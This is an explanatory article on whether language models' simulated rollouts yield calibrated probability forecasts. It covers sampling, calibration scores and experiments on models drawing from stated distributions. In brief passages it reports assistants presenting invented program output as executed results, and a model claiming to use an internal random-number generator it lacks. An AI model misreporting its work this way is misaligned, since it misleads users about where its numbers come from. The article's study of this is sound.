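# Do language models' simulated rollouts produce calibrated probability forecasts?

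## How a language model can arrive at a probability

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use these models for forecasting by asking how likely an event is and getting a number in reply. The model can arrive at that number in several ways, and users often can't tell from the reply which one it used. For example, a user may ask a chatbot to "simulate 1,000 runs" of an event and get back a count of 637, although no runs took place outside the text of the reply.

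Each of the five methods below uses a language model to estimate the probability that Mexico will beat South Africa in the opening match of the 2026 football World Cup. A statistical forecast in Fortune (2026) put a Mexican win at 65%, a draw at 21% and a South African win at 14%. The figures used to illustrate the methods are made up, except for the 65%.

| Method | What comes back | Model calls | Where chance enters | What someone counts |
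|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "Forecast: 62%" | One | The choice of words in the reply | Nothing |
| Narrated simulation | "In 1,000 simulated matches, Mexico won 637" | One | The choice of words in the reply | Nothing; the total is part of the text |
| Independent sampling | 50 replies, 41 with a Mexican win: 82% | 50 | The choice of words, afresh in every reply | Replies |
| Executed simulation | Program output: Mexico won about 65,000 of 100,000 matches | None if a person wrote the program, otherwise one or a few | A random-number generator | Runs of the program |
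| Ensemble | 64%, the mean of 62%, 58%, 70% and 66% | Usually one or more per forecast | Inside each of the forecasts | Nothing; someone takes an average |

### How the text comes about

*Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024) defines a language model as a function that takes the tokens so far (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software around the model picks one of these tokens, which is the only step that involves chance, then adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds of this.

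Temperature is a setting that controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 1, the software draws each token with the probability the model gave it. At any other positive temperature T, it raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one before drawing. Suppose the next word settles the match, and the model gives 65% to "Mexico", 21% to "draw" and 14% to "South Africa". At temperature 0.5, those become 87%, 9% and 4%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so Mexico wins every time. *Heads or Tails* (2025) points out that if a model gives heads a slightly higher probability than tails, this "greedy" sampling produces heads on every toss.

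The right temperature therefore depends on the method. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, ran their models at temperature 0 to reduce variation, which makes sense when a model states a single probability. It would not work for counting outcomes across repeated calls, since fifty calls would give more or less the same reply.

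Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues a document the way similar documents tend to continue. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, largely by rewarding the kinds of reply its developers want. This second stage changes the token probabilities, which need not match how often things happen, or even how often people write about them. For example, when picking a number from 1 to 100, the assistants in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) strayed much further from an even spread than the base models did (a median total variation distance of 0.842 against 0.241, where 0 is perfectly even).

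### What happens in each method

One way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it to state one. Schoenegger and colleagues' plainest prompt asks for an estimate between 0% and 100% in the format "Forecast: X%". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the model summaries of news sources and current prices from a prediction market, then asks for a probability for each listed outcome, with a three-sentence rationale. In both cases, the model generates the digits of "62%" as tokens, just as it generates the rest of its text. It may write pages of reasoning first, but the number does not come from counting simulated outcomes.

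A narrated simulation is physically the same process with different text around the number. The extra digit in "637 out of 1,000" compared with "62%" doesn't indicate greater precision, but the surrounding text can still be persuasive. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes that it will "call my internal pseudo-random number generator", although it had no such generator.

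Some narrated simulations list their runs one by one ("Run 1: 2–0. Run 2: 1–1."). These lists contain some randomness, because the software sampled the tokens at random. But the model generates each run with all the earlier ones in its context, so the runs are not independent trials. The same is true of the "self-consistency" prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues tested, which asks for three separate answers, each using different reasoning, in a single reply.

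Many assistants can now run code, so "Mexico won 637 of 1,000" may be the true output of a program. A reader can tell only from a record of what the software executed. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of real conversations, found assistants presenting invented output as the result of running code. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found such fabrications rarely, and only in smaller models. But a model of any size will produce imagined runs if a user explicitly asks for them.

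Independent sampling means making many separate calls with the same prompt, each with no memory of the others, at a temperature above zero. The result depends heavily on what the prompt asks for. Yang and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no decision ten times and took the fraction of yes answers as the probability. This vote share can only move in steps of 10 percentage points and, more seriously, it can misstate the probability. If the evidence supports a 65% chance that Mexico will win, "yes" is the best answer to "will Mexico win?" on every call, so a model that always gives the best answer produces a vote share of 100%.

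NDTV's *Who Will Win FIFA World Cup 2026?* (2026) put the same question to four chatbots, and all four named Spain. The prompt had asked for the team with the maximum probability, so their agreement is unsurprising and doesn't mean that Spain is certain to win a tournament of 48 teams.

The alternative is to ask for a rollout in each call. A rollout is one run of an imagined or computed future, from the present to an outcome, though some papers, including Yang and colleagues', also use the word for any single sampled answer. With rollouts, the model should write a Mexican win in some replies and a draw or a defeat in others, and the share of wins could in principle be 65%. But models may not produce these outcomes in the right proportions, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests.

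For one-word answers, a single call to the model can replace repeated sampling if the provider reveals the token probabilities for "yes" and "no". These are the shares that a very long series of one-word replies at temperature 1 would approach. A reader commenting on dynomight's *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), a blog post on GPT-4's forecasts, asked why the author had not looked at these token probabilities. They are still probabilities of an answer, so the problem with yes-or-no verdicts remains.

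In an executed simulation, a computer actually runs a process many times. The statisticians behind the World Cup forecast explain their method with loaded dice, where Mexico's die rolls an average of 1.9 goals in the opening match and South Africa's 0.7. According to IFLScience, they fed such averages into two independent Poisson distributions, a standard formula that gives the probability of each possible count from its average. A single match doesn't need to be simulated. With those averages, the probability of a 0–0 draw is about 7.4%, 1–1 about 9.9%, 2–2 about 3.3% and all higher draws together about 0.5%, for a total that matches the published 21%. Simulation is useful for a whole tournament, where each result changes who plays whom next. The statisticians simulated the tournament 100,000 times, with extra time where needed and a coin flip for penalty shootouts.

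The program uses no information about football beyond its inputs. If the inputs are 1.3 goals for both teams, the same formula puts a Mexican win at 37%. This dependence on inputs matters when a language model writes the program, as models now can. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasting agents (models that search and use tools over several steps) a tool that executes their code, and simulation is one of its intended uses. The guidance for agents in *AlphaBet* (2026) recommends simulation when several uncertain quantities interact, such as the remaining games of a season, but only with numbers the agent found in its research, because a simulation run on a guess still produces a guess.

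An ensemble combines several forecasts, usually by taking their mean or median. The forecasts may come from different models, from one model asked repeatedly, or from one model asked in different words. Yang and colleagues averaged the answers to four wordings of a prompt. They also tried a two-call version that asks for the probability of yes and, separately, the probability of no. If a model gives Mexico a 62% chance of winning and a 44% chance of not winning, the two answers add up to 106%. Subtracting the 44% from 100% gives a 56% chance of winning, and averaging that with the 62% gives a forecast of 59%. An ensemble can combine forecasts from any of the other four methods, and how much the averaging helps depends on whether the forecasts' errors differ.

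### Calibration and the scores that measure it

One match cannot show which forecast was right, because a Mexican win and a draw are both possible whether the chance of a win was 65% or 82%. Forecasters can only be judged over many questions. The usual test is calibration, which means that events given a probability p should happen about a fraction p of the time.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 events an 80% chance, and 60 of them happen. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Two scores measure this error.

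The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Each of the 60 events that happened contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the other 40 contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The average is 0.28. Lower scores are better, so these 80% forecasts did worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

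Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only the gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. The evaluator sorts forecasts into bins (Yang and colleagues use ten) and, for each bin, takes the absolute difference between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. In the example, every forecast falls in one bin, so the ECE is |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.20.

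If the model had said 60% every time, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.24, but it would have given the same answer to every question. A forecaster who uses only the base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened, has this weakness and may be perfectly calibrated yet unable to tell a likely event from an unlikely one. Base rates are still useful, and *AlphaBet* gives a formula for them: if something happened k times in n years, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is 1 − exp(−kt/n). Three events in ten years therefore imply about a 14% chance of another in the next six months.

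A second forecaster facing the same 100 events says 90% for fifty of them, of which 45 happen, and 30% for the other fifty, of which 15 happen. The ECE is again zero, but the Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.15, entirely because this forecaster sorts the events into more and less likely groups. dynomight expresses the Brier score as a penalty for miscalibration, plus the uncertainty in the questions themselves, minus "resolution", which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen often from events that happen rarely. For the second forecaster, that is 0 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15.

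The two qualities can conflict. Yang and colleagues imagine two events with true probabilities of 90% and 10%. A forecaster who says 100% and 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.10 and an ECE of 0.10, while one who says 50% for both has a Brier score of 0.25 and an ECE of 0. Most people would prefer the first forecaster's advice, unless a single wrong forecast of 100% could ruin them. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything about the events.

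### Counting how stories end

A short argument for expecting simulated rollouts to be calibrated comes from the comments under dynomight's post. One reader had remarked that base models, unlike chat models, are in some cases perfectly calibrated, and dynomight found this intuitive because their training rewards accurate probabilities for the next token. A commenter called Sune disagreed, writing that it would be intuitive if one described the situation as a story, let the model continue it many times at random, and counted how many continuations ended with the event happening. But a model that outputs a number has been trained on which numbers people write in such places, and Sune saw no obvious reason why those should be well calibrated. Another commenter, justinpombrio, added that if people round their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a model that imitates them well will round too.

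The story-continuation proposal is to sample rollouts independently. This is sound in principle, because a base model that has learned its training text well, sampled at temperature 1, should produce each kind of ending about as often as it occurs in similar text. Sune's conditions were that the details in the prompt must be representative and that the stories in the training data must not favour one type of ending.

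Text does not reliably show outcomes as often as they happen. Sports writers dwell on upsets, and novelists seldom let the favourite win comfortably. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* makes the related argument that a base model predicts what text comes next and does not run one particular simulation of reality. Its example is a prompt that a model confidently attributes to The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Counting the endings of a thousand continuations of that prompt would estimate how satirists finish their articles. After post-training, an assistant's token probabilities also no longer follow the training text closely, even where that text was a good guide to real outcomes.

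So a figure of 65% for Mexico could be a sound summary of the evidence, a figure that football writers habitually use, or a number that often follows the words "I ran 1,000 simulations". A reader couldn't tell from the figure alone which it was, or whether it carried any information about the world.

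## What a count over simulated runs can estimate in theory

Counting works best when the runs actually take place and do not affect each other. Suppose a user makes N separate calls, each asking for a single rollout of the match, and counts the Mexican wins. Let m be the probability that a rollout from this model and prompt ends in a Mexican win, and let q be the true probability that Mexico will win.

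### What independent runs converge on

The number of wins behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability m. The share of wins has mean m and variance m(1 − m)/N, so it approaches m as N grows. It does not approach q, because the model generates every run. The same holds when researchers grade a model's sampled answers to questions with known solutions. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) notes that the average grade over independent answers is an unbiased estimate of that particular model's success rate.

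To find how far the share lands from q, write its error as (share − m) + (m − q) and square it. The first part averages zero, so the cross term drops out, which leaves:

expected squared error = (m − q)² + m(1 − m)/N

Suppose the model's probability is 0.6 and the true one is 0.7.

| Runs (N) | Model's own error, (m − q)² | Noise, m(1 − m)/N | Expected squared error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
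| 1 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.460 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.244 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.222 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.220 |

The last column adds q(1 − q) = 0.21, which even a perfect forecast would score because the match itself is uncertain. Ten runs score barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and a single run scores far worse. At 24 runs, sampling noise adds as much to the score as the model's own error. Beyond a hundred or so, extra runs barely improve the score because the model's probability is still ten percentage points off.

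Weather services face the same trade-off when they run a weather model from many slightly different starting points and count the runs in which it rains. *On the effect of ensemble size* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) generalised the results of four earlier papers on how the number of runs affects the Brier score.

### When every run is a best guess

In the formula, m can take any value, including one far from the probability the model would state if asked. The yes-or-no vote is the extreme case. If Mexico has a 70% chance of winning, answering yes on every call is right 70% of the time, while answering yes on 70% of the calls and no on the rest is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A model that answers as accurately as it can therefore always answers yes, so m is 1, the noise is zero and the squared error is 0.09 at any N. The count is 30 points too high but comes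 out the same every time, and a user could easily mistake that consistency for certainty.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, attribute this collapse to a change in the training objective. Post-training rewards individual replies rather than a match with the training text. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best reply, although developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the base model. A base model that faithfully imitates its training text also collapses when the prompt reads like a request for a prediction, because the text that follows such requests usually consists of people's best guesses. Wagner and Abend conclude that, unless someone trains a separate probability estimator, the sound way to get the probability of an event is to ask the model for the number.

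A rollout prompt doesn't ask the model to predict the outcome directly, but the model still has to choose what happens next at each step of the simulation, and it may choose the most likely event every time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) found that current reasoning models told to pick one of two options with probability 2/3 pick it almost every time.

How well a single stated probability summarizes a model's belief seems to depend on the model. In a study of simulated consumers, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), the choice probabilities a model stated differed from those implied by its actual choices and produced a markedly different demand curve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's underlying belief about a case from many of its responses, then measured how much of that belief's predictive performance remained when using only the model's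 answer to a direct question about the probability. That answer retained over 90% of the performance for the best models, but much less for weak models. Sampling a strong model many times may therefore add little to asking it once for a probability.

### Runs that depend on each other

The noise term m(1 − m)/N assumes that no run influences another. Runs listed in a single reply break that assumption. For example, if Mexico wins comfortably in the first run, later runs may be more likely to resemble it.

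Let ρ be the correlation between any two runs. The variance of the count is the sum of N variances, each m(1 − m), and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρm(1 − m). The total is Nm(1 − m) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ], where the bracket is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. The N runs therefore estimate m as precisely as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent runs would. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) takes this formula from survey statistics, where people from one household tend to resemble each other, so interviewing all of them yields less information than interviewing the same number of strangers.

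If the correlation between runs is 0.2, a value assumed here for illustration, a thousand runs give about as much information as five independent ones (1,000/200.8). The standard deviation of the share is then about 22 percentage points, against 1.5 for a thousand independent runs. More runs would barely help, since the effective number of runs can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five.

Separate calls to a model are approximately independent. Bay and Yearick used a public log in which a small model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. After accounting for the problem's difficulty, the correlation between attempts at the same problem was about 0.0007. With that correlation, 50 calls give as much information as 48 independent ones.

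*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a much less favorable figure, with ten repeated ratings by one model worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. The two results are compatible because the second measures correlation across many items. A model that misjudges an item tends to misjudge it again on the next call, so its ratings of that item share a mistake even if the calls are independent. In the error formula, this shared mistake is m − q.

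Dependence can also make a count too regular. Foster had models make ten choices in a row at stated odds, showing them their earlier choices each time. With odds of one half, all 48 sequences from Google's Gemma 4 contained exactly five of each option, although independent choices would give an even split in only about 12 of 48. With a stated probability of 1/3, the model chose the named option exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. These choices are negatively correlated, meaning that each choice makes the same choice less likely later on. The count hardly varies, but this doesn't make it good evidence, because the model was in effect filling a quota. In a forecasting question no one supplies the odds, so a model that behaves this way would have to set the quota itself, and the count over its runs would amount to a stated probability.

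### Errors along a chain

Many forecasting questions concern events that happen only if several steps all succeed. Suppose a bill must pass five votes, each with a 90% chance given that it has passed the earlier ones. Its chance of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a model estimates 95% for each vote, its overall estimate is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so an error of five points at each step produces an error of 18 points at the end. Over twenty votes, the same error at each step would turn 12% into 36%.

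Counting rollouts cannot correct this, because m includes the inflated steps. A thousand independent rollouts would estimate the 77% precisely. If the model also takes the most likely branch at each vote, the bill passes in every rollout, and the estimate is 100%.

Errors compound along the chain when they lean the same way. A model that puts two of the votes at 95%, two at 85% and one at 90% gets 59% for the whole chain, the same as if it had made no errors. So a consistent bias, such as expecting plans to succeed, does more harm in a long rollout than larger errors in mixed directions. Experiments are needed to measure how fast errors grow in the rollouts that models actually write.

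### What "637 of 1,000" measures

In a narrated simulation, no runs take place, so N is zero. If the model writes "637 wins out of 1,000", the 637 is one draw from its distribution over numbers that could appear at that point in the text. Another draw might have been 612 or 684.

The binomial margin of error describes how counts vary between batches of real, independent runs, so it doesn't apply when a model writes "637 of 1,000" without running the simulations. For a thousand real runs, the standard deviation would be √(0.637 × 0.363/1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error would be 3 points either way. A reader who sees "637 of 1,000" is likely to assume a similar margin. Asking for a million simulations would shrink that implied margin to a tenth of a point without changing how the model produces the digits.

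A simple test is to send the same prompt many times in separate calls, at a temperature above zero, and compare the standard deviation of the totals with the binomial value. Totals from thirty batches of 1,000 real runs would have a standard deviation between about 1.1 and 1.9 percentage points 95% of the time. If the narrated totals have a standard deviation of 5 points instead, they vary as much as counts over about 92 runs would, since 0.637 × 0.363/0.05² is about 92. If nearly every reply contains the same total, the model tends to repeat one number. Either result shows that the total is not a count over a thousand independent runs of one fixed process.

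Real runs can fail the test. A program that starts its random-number generator from a fixed seed gives the same total every time. An assistant that writes a new program for each call may assume 1.9 goals for Mexico in one and 1.6 in the next, which makes the totals scatter too much even though a computer did all the counting. Narrated totals could also pass by happening to scatter by about the right amount. Even when the runs are real, a scatter of 1.5 points does not show how far m is from q.

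Repeating the prompt is still useful. The mean of thirty narrated totals is an ensemble forecast, and its sampling error can be estimated from their spread. If the totals have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the mean is 5/√30, or about 0.9 points. This measures how precisely the mean estimates the model's average answer to this prompt.

### Why listing scenarios could still help

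A narrated simulation may have value even though the runs are fictitious. To write one, a model may list ways the match could go and weigh them, and probability theory has a rule for combining such a list. If the scenarios s do not overlap and together cover every possibility, then

P(A) = Σ P(s) P(A|s)

An event's probability can be calculated by multiplying the probability of each scenario by the probability of the event within it, then adding up the results. Suppose Mexico has a 68% chance of scoring first and then wins 84% of the time, while South Africa has a 25% chance of scoring first and Mexico then wins 32% of the time. In the remaining 7% of cases nobody scores, so Mexico can't win. Mexico's chance of winning is 0.68 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.32, or about 65%. This calculation uses no simulated runs, so it has no sampling noise.

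A count over simulated runs can improve on a direct answer only if the model predicts the individual steps better than it predicts the outcome directly. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) suggests why this might be common. Text usually covers a few closely related topics at a time. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages link France directly to its capital's climate. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two connections that are common in its training text instead of one that is rare.

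They proved a version of this for a simple chain of variables. If the model sees only neighbouring pairs during training, estimates that pass through the intermediate variables are less biased than direct ones. To test the idea in more complex cases, they trained small language models from scratch on samples from artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables that influence each other. Certain pairs of variables never appeared together in training. For these pairs, they compared the model's direct estimate with an average over ten sampled chains of intermediate variables.

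The chains gave clearly better estimates when each training sample had covered a neighbourhood of variables that influence each other, but no substantial advantage when the samples had covered nearly all the variables at once. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help at all. When the training samples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the models never learned individual steps reliable enough to chain together. When direct estimates were inaccurate, they tended to be close to the target's base rate.

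This result supports working through scenarios, but it came from ten independently sampled chains, each ending in a probability read from the model's output. A single reply that mentions a thousand runs is only one chain. Prystawski and colleagues found that estimates from few chains had large errors, because intermediate steps add variance that averaging has to remove.

Current models show less benefit. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty pump or conflicting reports from news sources with known track records. In separate calls, each model estimated the probabilities of an event, of each possible hidden cause, and of the event given each cause. Potash then combined the estimates for the causes into the scenario sum and compared it with the model's direct estimate and the correct probability.

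OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the direct answer and the sum. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, the average gap corresponds to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. In every model, large gaps tended to occur with large errors, so the comparison can flag doubtful answers before anyone knows the outcome. But the sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer on only 39% to 49% of items, depending on the model. Longer reasoning did not make models more consistent.

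These tasks gave the models the scenarios and all the evidence they needed, so they could not show whether listing scenarios helps a model consider paths it would otherwise neglect. That may be the main benefit of listing them on an open question about the future. But a list can also mislead. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) discusses experiments in which people judge the probability that someone is "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer" differently from the probability that the person is a lawyer, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Naming typical examples can raise the estimate, and naming rare ones can lower it. If language models respond similarly, a narrated simulation that opens with three dramatic South African victories could shift the forecast without adding information.

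### Mental simulation in people, and a parallel in models

Zhu and colleagues explain such effects by proposing that people judge probabilities through simulation. Their example is a coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls at coconuts on sticks. Someone judging whether a throw will succeed can remember past throws or imagine the paths of new ones, then compare the number of successes with the number of failures. Examples that come to mind more easily appear more often in this mental sample, so the wording of a question affects the estimate.

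People can imagine only a few throws, and raw counts over a few runs are too extreme. One imagined success out of one would imply a probability of 100%. The "Bayesian sampler" therefore combines the count with a mild prior expectation. With S successes in N imagined runs, the estimate is

(S + β)/(N + 2β)

where β sets how strongly the prior pulls the estimate towards 50%. With β = 1, one success out of one gives 2/3.

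This hedging makes estimates more accurate when samples are small. If the true probability is 0.7 and a person imagines five throws, the raw share has an expected squared error of 0.042, while the hedged estimate with β = 1 has 0.025. The same formula applies to counts over independent calls to a language model. If ten out of ten rollouts end in a Mexican win, it gives 92%. With a thousand runs the hedging makes almost no difference, and it cannot correct a model whose m is wrong.

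The drawback is that a person's estimates can contradict each other. After one imagined throw that hits the coconut and knocks it off, the formula gives 2/3 for a hit, 2/3 for a hit that knocks it off and 1/3 for a hit that does not. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. People's judgments show similar mismatches. A rival theory from Costello and Watts holds that people misread some of the cases they remember, and it predicts the same average judgments for single events. Zhu and colleagues also assume for simplicity that mental samples are independent, though they accept that real ones must depend on each other. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) presents a later version of the theory that allows for this dependence.

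Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. They asked the models to state the probabilities of 24 pairs of events and their combinations, such as rain, cold, or both on a random day in England in 2025. One check uses the rule that P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) must be zero. If the true values are 30%, 20% and 50%, a Bayesian sampler with N = 8 and β = 1 would on average report 34%, 26% and 50%, a surplus of 10 percentage points. The models' answers also deviated in this direction, and the surplus grew when a rule had more positive terms than negative ones, as it does in people. Larger models deviated less.

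When Zhu and Griffiths repeated each prompt five times at temperature 1, the answers varied most for probabilities near 50% and least near 0% and 100%. Counts over a few runs vary in the same way, because their variance is proportional to m(1 − m), where m is the probability that the event occurs in a single run, and this is largest when m is one half.

There is only weak evidence that the models were running small simulations internally. Anything that pulls answers towards 50% produces the surplus, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question has a surplus of 50 points. Zhu and Griffiths accept that the data cannot distinguish the Bayesian sampler from Costello and Watts's theory. They explain the result by arguing that next-word prediction resembles Bayesian inference, with the prompt in place of the mental samples, which does not require the model to simulate anything. The models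 might also have learned human habits of judgment from their training text.

The pattern may not have lasted, either. In Potash's tests, the probabilities that current models gave to a full set of alternatives typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%. The remaining inconsistencies differed between models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give direct answers that were higher than the sum of their own scenario probabilities, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give lower ones. Potash takes this as a sign that the errors come from each model's training rather than from a shared rule of thumb.

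## Experiments with coins, dice and surveys, where the right distribution is known

When a count over rollouts misses the true probability, either the model misjudged the odds or it judged them well but failed to produce outcomes at that rate. Experiments with coins and dice can separate these two causes because the prompt can state the odds. A model told to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30% doesn't need to estimate the odds, and if it samples properly, about 70% of separate calls will return A.

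Most of these experiments measure the error as a total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the observed shares. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, a model that answers A every time is off by 0.3 on each, so its TV is 0.30. A model that always gives the most likely answer has a TV of one minus that answer's target probability.

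### One draw per call

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o with 200 separate calls per task at temperature 1. When they asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78% of calls and never gave 85 of the 100 possible numbers. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

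Stating the odds in the prompt made the answers even more repetitive. With a target of 70% A and 30% B, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. With the odds swapped, it answered B in all 200, so the instruction did affect its answers. Another prompt asked for 1 and 5 half the time each, and never 2, 3 or 4. The model returned 1 in every call, which avoided the excluded numbers but did not produce the even split. It responded to a distribution as though the prompt had named a best answer, which is what the argument about best guesses predicts.

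The problem also appears when the draw is a detail in a longer text, as it would be in a rollout. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026), six models each wrote 1,000 image descriptions of a person wearing a coat, each in a separate call. The prompt gave target percentages for gender, ethnicity and coat color, and an average and spread for height. Llama-3.3-70B described a green coat 96% of the time, although seven colors should have been equally common. GPT-4o never described a Hispanic person, although the target was 20%. The standard deviation of height should have been 10 cm, but it ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm across the models. Rollouts written this way would contain very few unusual outcomes, even if the prompt gave the right odds.

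### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues then tried ten kinds of prompt on five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and three distributions over five options. They used eight kinds to request one draw per call and the other two to request the whole distribution at once.

| What the prompt contained or asked for | Output of one call | Mean TV |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a draw | One draw | 0.52 |
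| A report of how skewed the model's earlier answers were | One draw | 0.47 |
| An apology for unclear instructions, then the target again | One draw | 0.48 |
| The same report, phrased as being about "the assistant" | One draw | 0.50 |
| An explicit warning about this bias | One draw | 0.52 |
| Twenty example draws in the right proportions | One draw | 0.50 |
| Four steps of silent reasoning | One draw | 0.43 |
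| A sampling algorithm to work through in text | One draw | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 draws | Twenty draws | 0.03 |
| A table of probabilities | The distribution | 0.03 |

The plain request did hardly better than a model that always gave the most likely answer, which would score 0.54 on these targets. The silent reasoning helped with the fair coin (TV 0.11) but only a little with a uniform choice among five numbers (0.70).

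The sampling algorithm failed. The prompt told the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and then find the option whose range contained it. For the 70/30 choice, any number below 0.7 meant A. Over 200 calls, GPT-4o wrote numbers from 0.23 to 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.29 for uniformly random numbers. All of them were below 0.7, so the answer was A every time. The model followed the procedure correctly in all 200 calls, but it generated the number as text instead of drawing it at random. On two of the five-option targets, the answer matched the number in only 38% and 20% of calls. A narrated simulation that describes "drawing a random number for each match" has the same weakness.

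With one of the two successful prompts, the model only wrote down a table of probabilities. A program then made 200 draws from it, so the remaining error is about what chance would produce.

The lists came from the model alone, and some were too accurate to be random. For the even choice among five numbers, ten lists of 20 together matched the target exactly, whereas 200 random draws would typically miss it by about 0.06. The ten lists also had nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96 on every target, and the coin lists tended to alternate between heads and tails. The model produced the right proportions by following a fixed pattern, much as the models in Foster's experiment filled a quota.

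List length also matters, because a one-item list cannot show a proportion. With one-item lists, the error returned in full, with a total variation distance between 0.30 and 0.60 on four targets. With two items, the error fell by roughly half or more on three of the four targets, and with 20 items it was at most 0.08 on all four.

### What a list of runs can show

If a user asks for 1,000 simulated tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and the model reports 700 heads, the count matches the probability given in the prompt. The lists that Jang and colleagues collected were accurate because the model already had the distribution and only needed to write it out.

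These results show that the frequency of an outcome across a batch of simulated runs can accurately reflect its probability, but they give no reason to think that writing the runs helps a model find a probability it could not already state.

Models don't follow the right distribution very faithfully in long lists, either. Zhao and colleagues ran the closest available test of asking a model to "simulate 1,000 runs". They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 values from each of 15 distributions, first in a single reply and then in 1,000 separate calls. They checked the values with a statistical test that a real random-number generator would fail about 1% of the time. In a single reply, the median model passed on one of the 15 distributions and the best model passed on six. In separate calls, ten of the eleven models passed on none.

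One of the 15 targets was again an event with a 70% chance. When models listed all their samples in a single reply, the median model's share of successes was off by about 6 percentage points and the worst model's by 16. The standard deviation for 1,000 real runs is 1.4 points, so most of these lists were less accurate than a short program's output would be, even though the prompt gave the correct probability. When each sample came from a separate call, seven models were off by 29 to 32 points, roughly the error from giving the more likely outcome every time.

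Asking for a longer list can increase the error. Zhao and colleagues varied the list length from 50 to 2,000 values for two models. The error first fell, as later values compensated for earlier ones, then rose steadily beyond about 1,000 values. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports that some lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated every ten values, and that some models failed to keep count of the values they had written.

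Gu and colleagues' *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) suggested that the best models could approximate simple distributions. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the experiment collected all 100 samples in one reply, so it couldn't distinguish independent draws from a list in which later entries offset earlier ones.

Most narrated simulations give only a total, without listing the individual runs. This avoids the errors that occur in long lists, but the total is just another way of stating a probability.

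### Newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, and Jang and colleagues repeated the main tests on five others. GPT-5.4's answers varied more than GPT-4o's. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, it used 59 of the 100 numbers, and its most common pick, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4's TV was 0.13 on the 70/30 choice but 0.50 on a target with two peaks. Across the five models and five targets, TV was above 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases with single draws and never above 0.05 with lists of 20.

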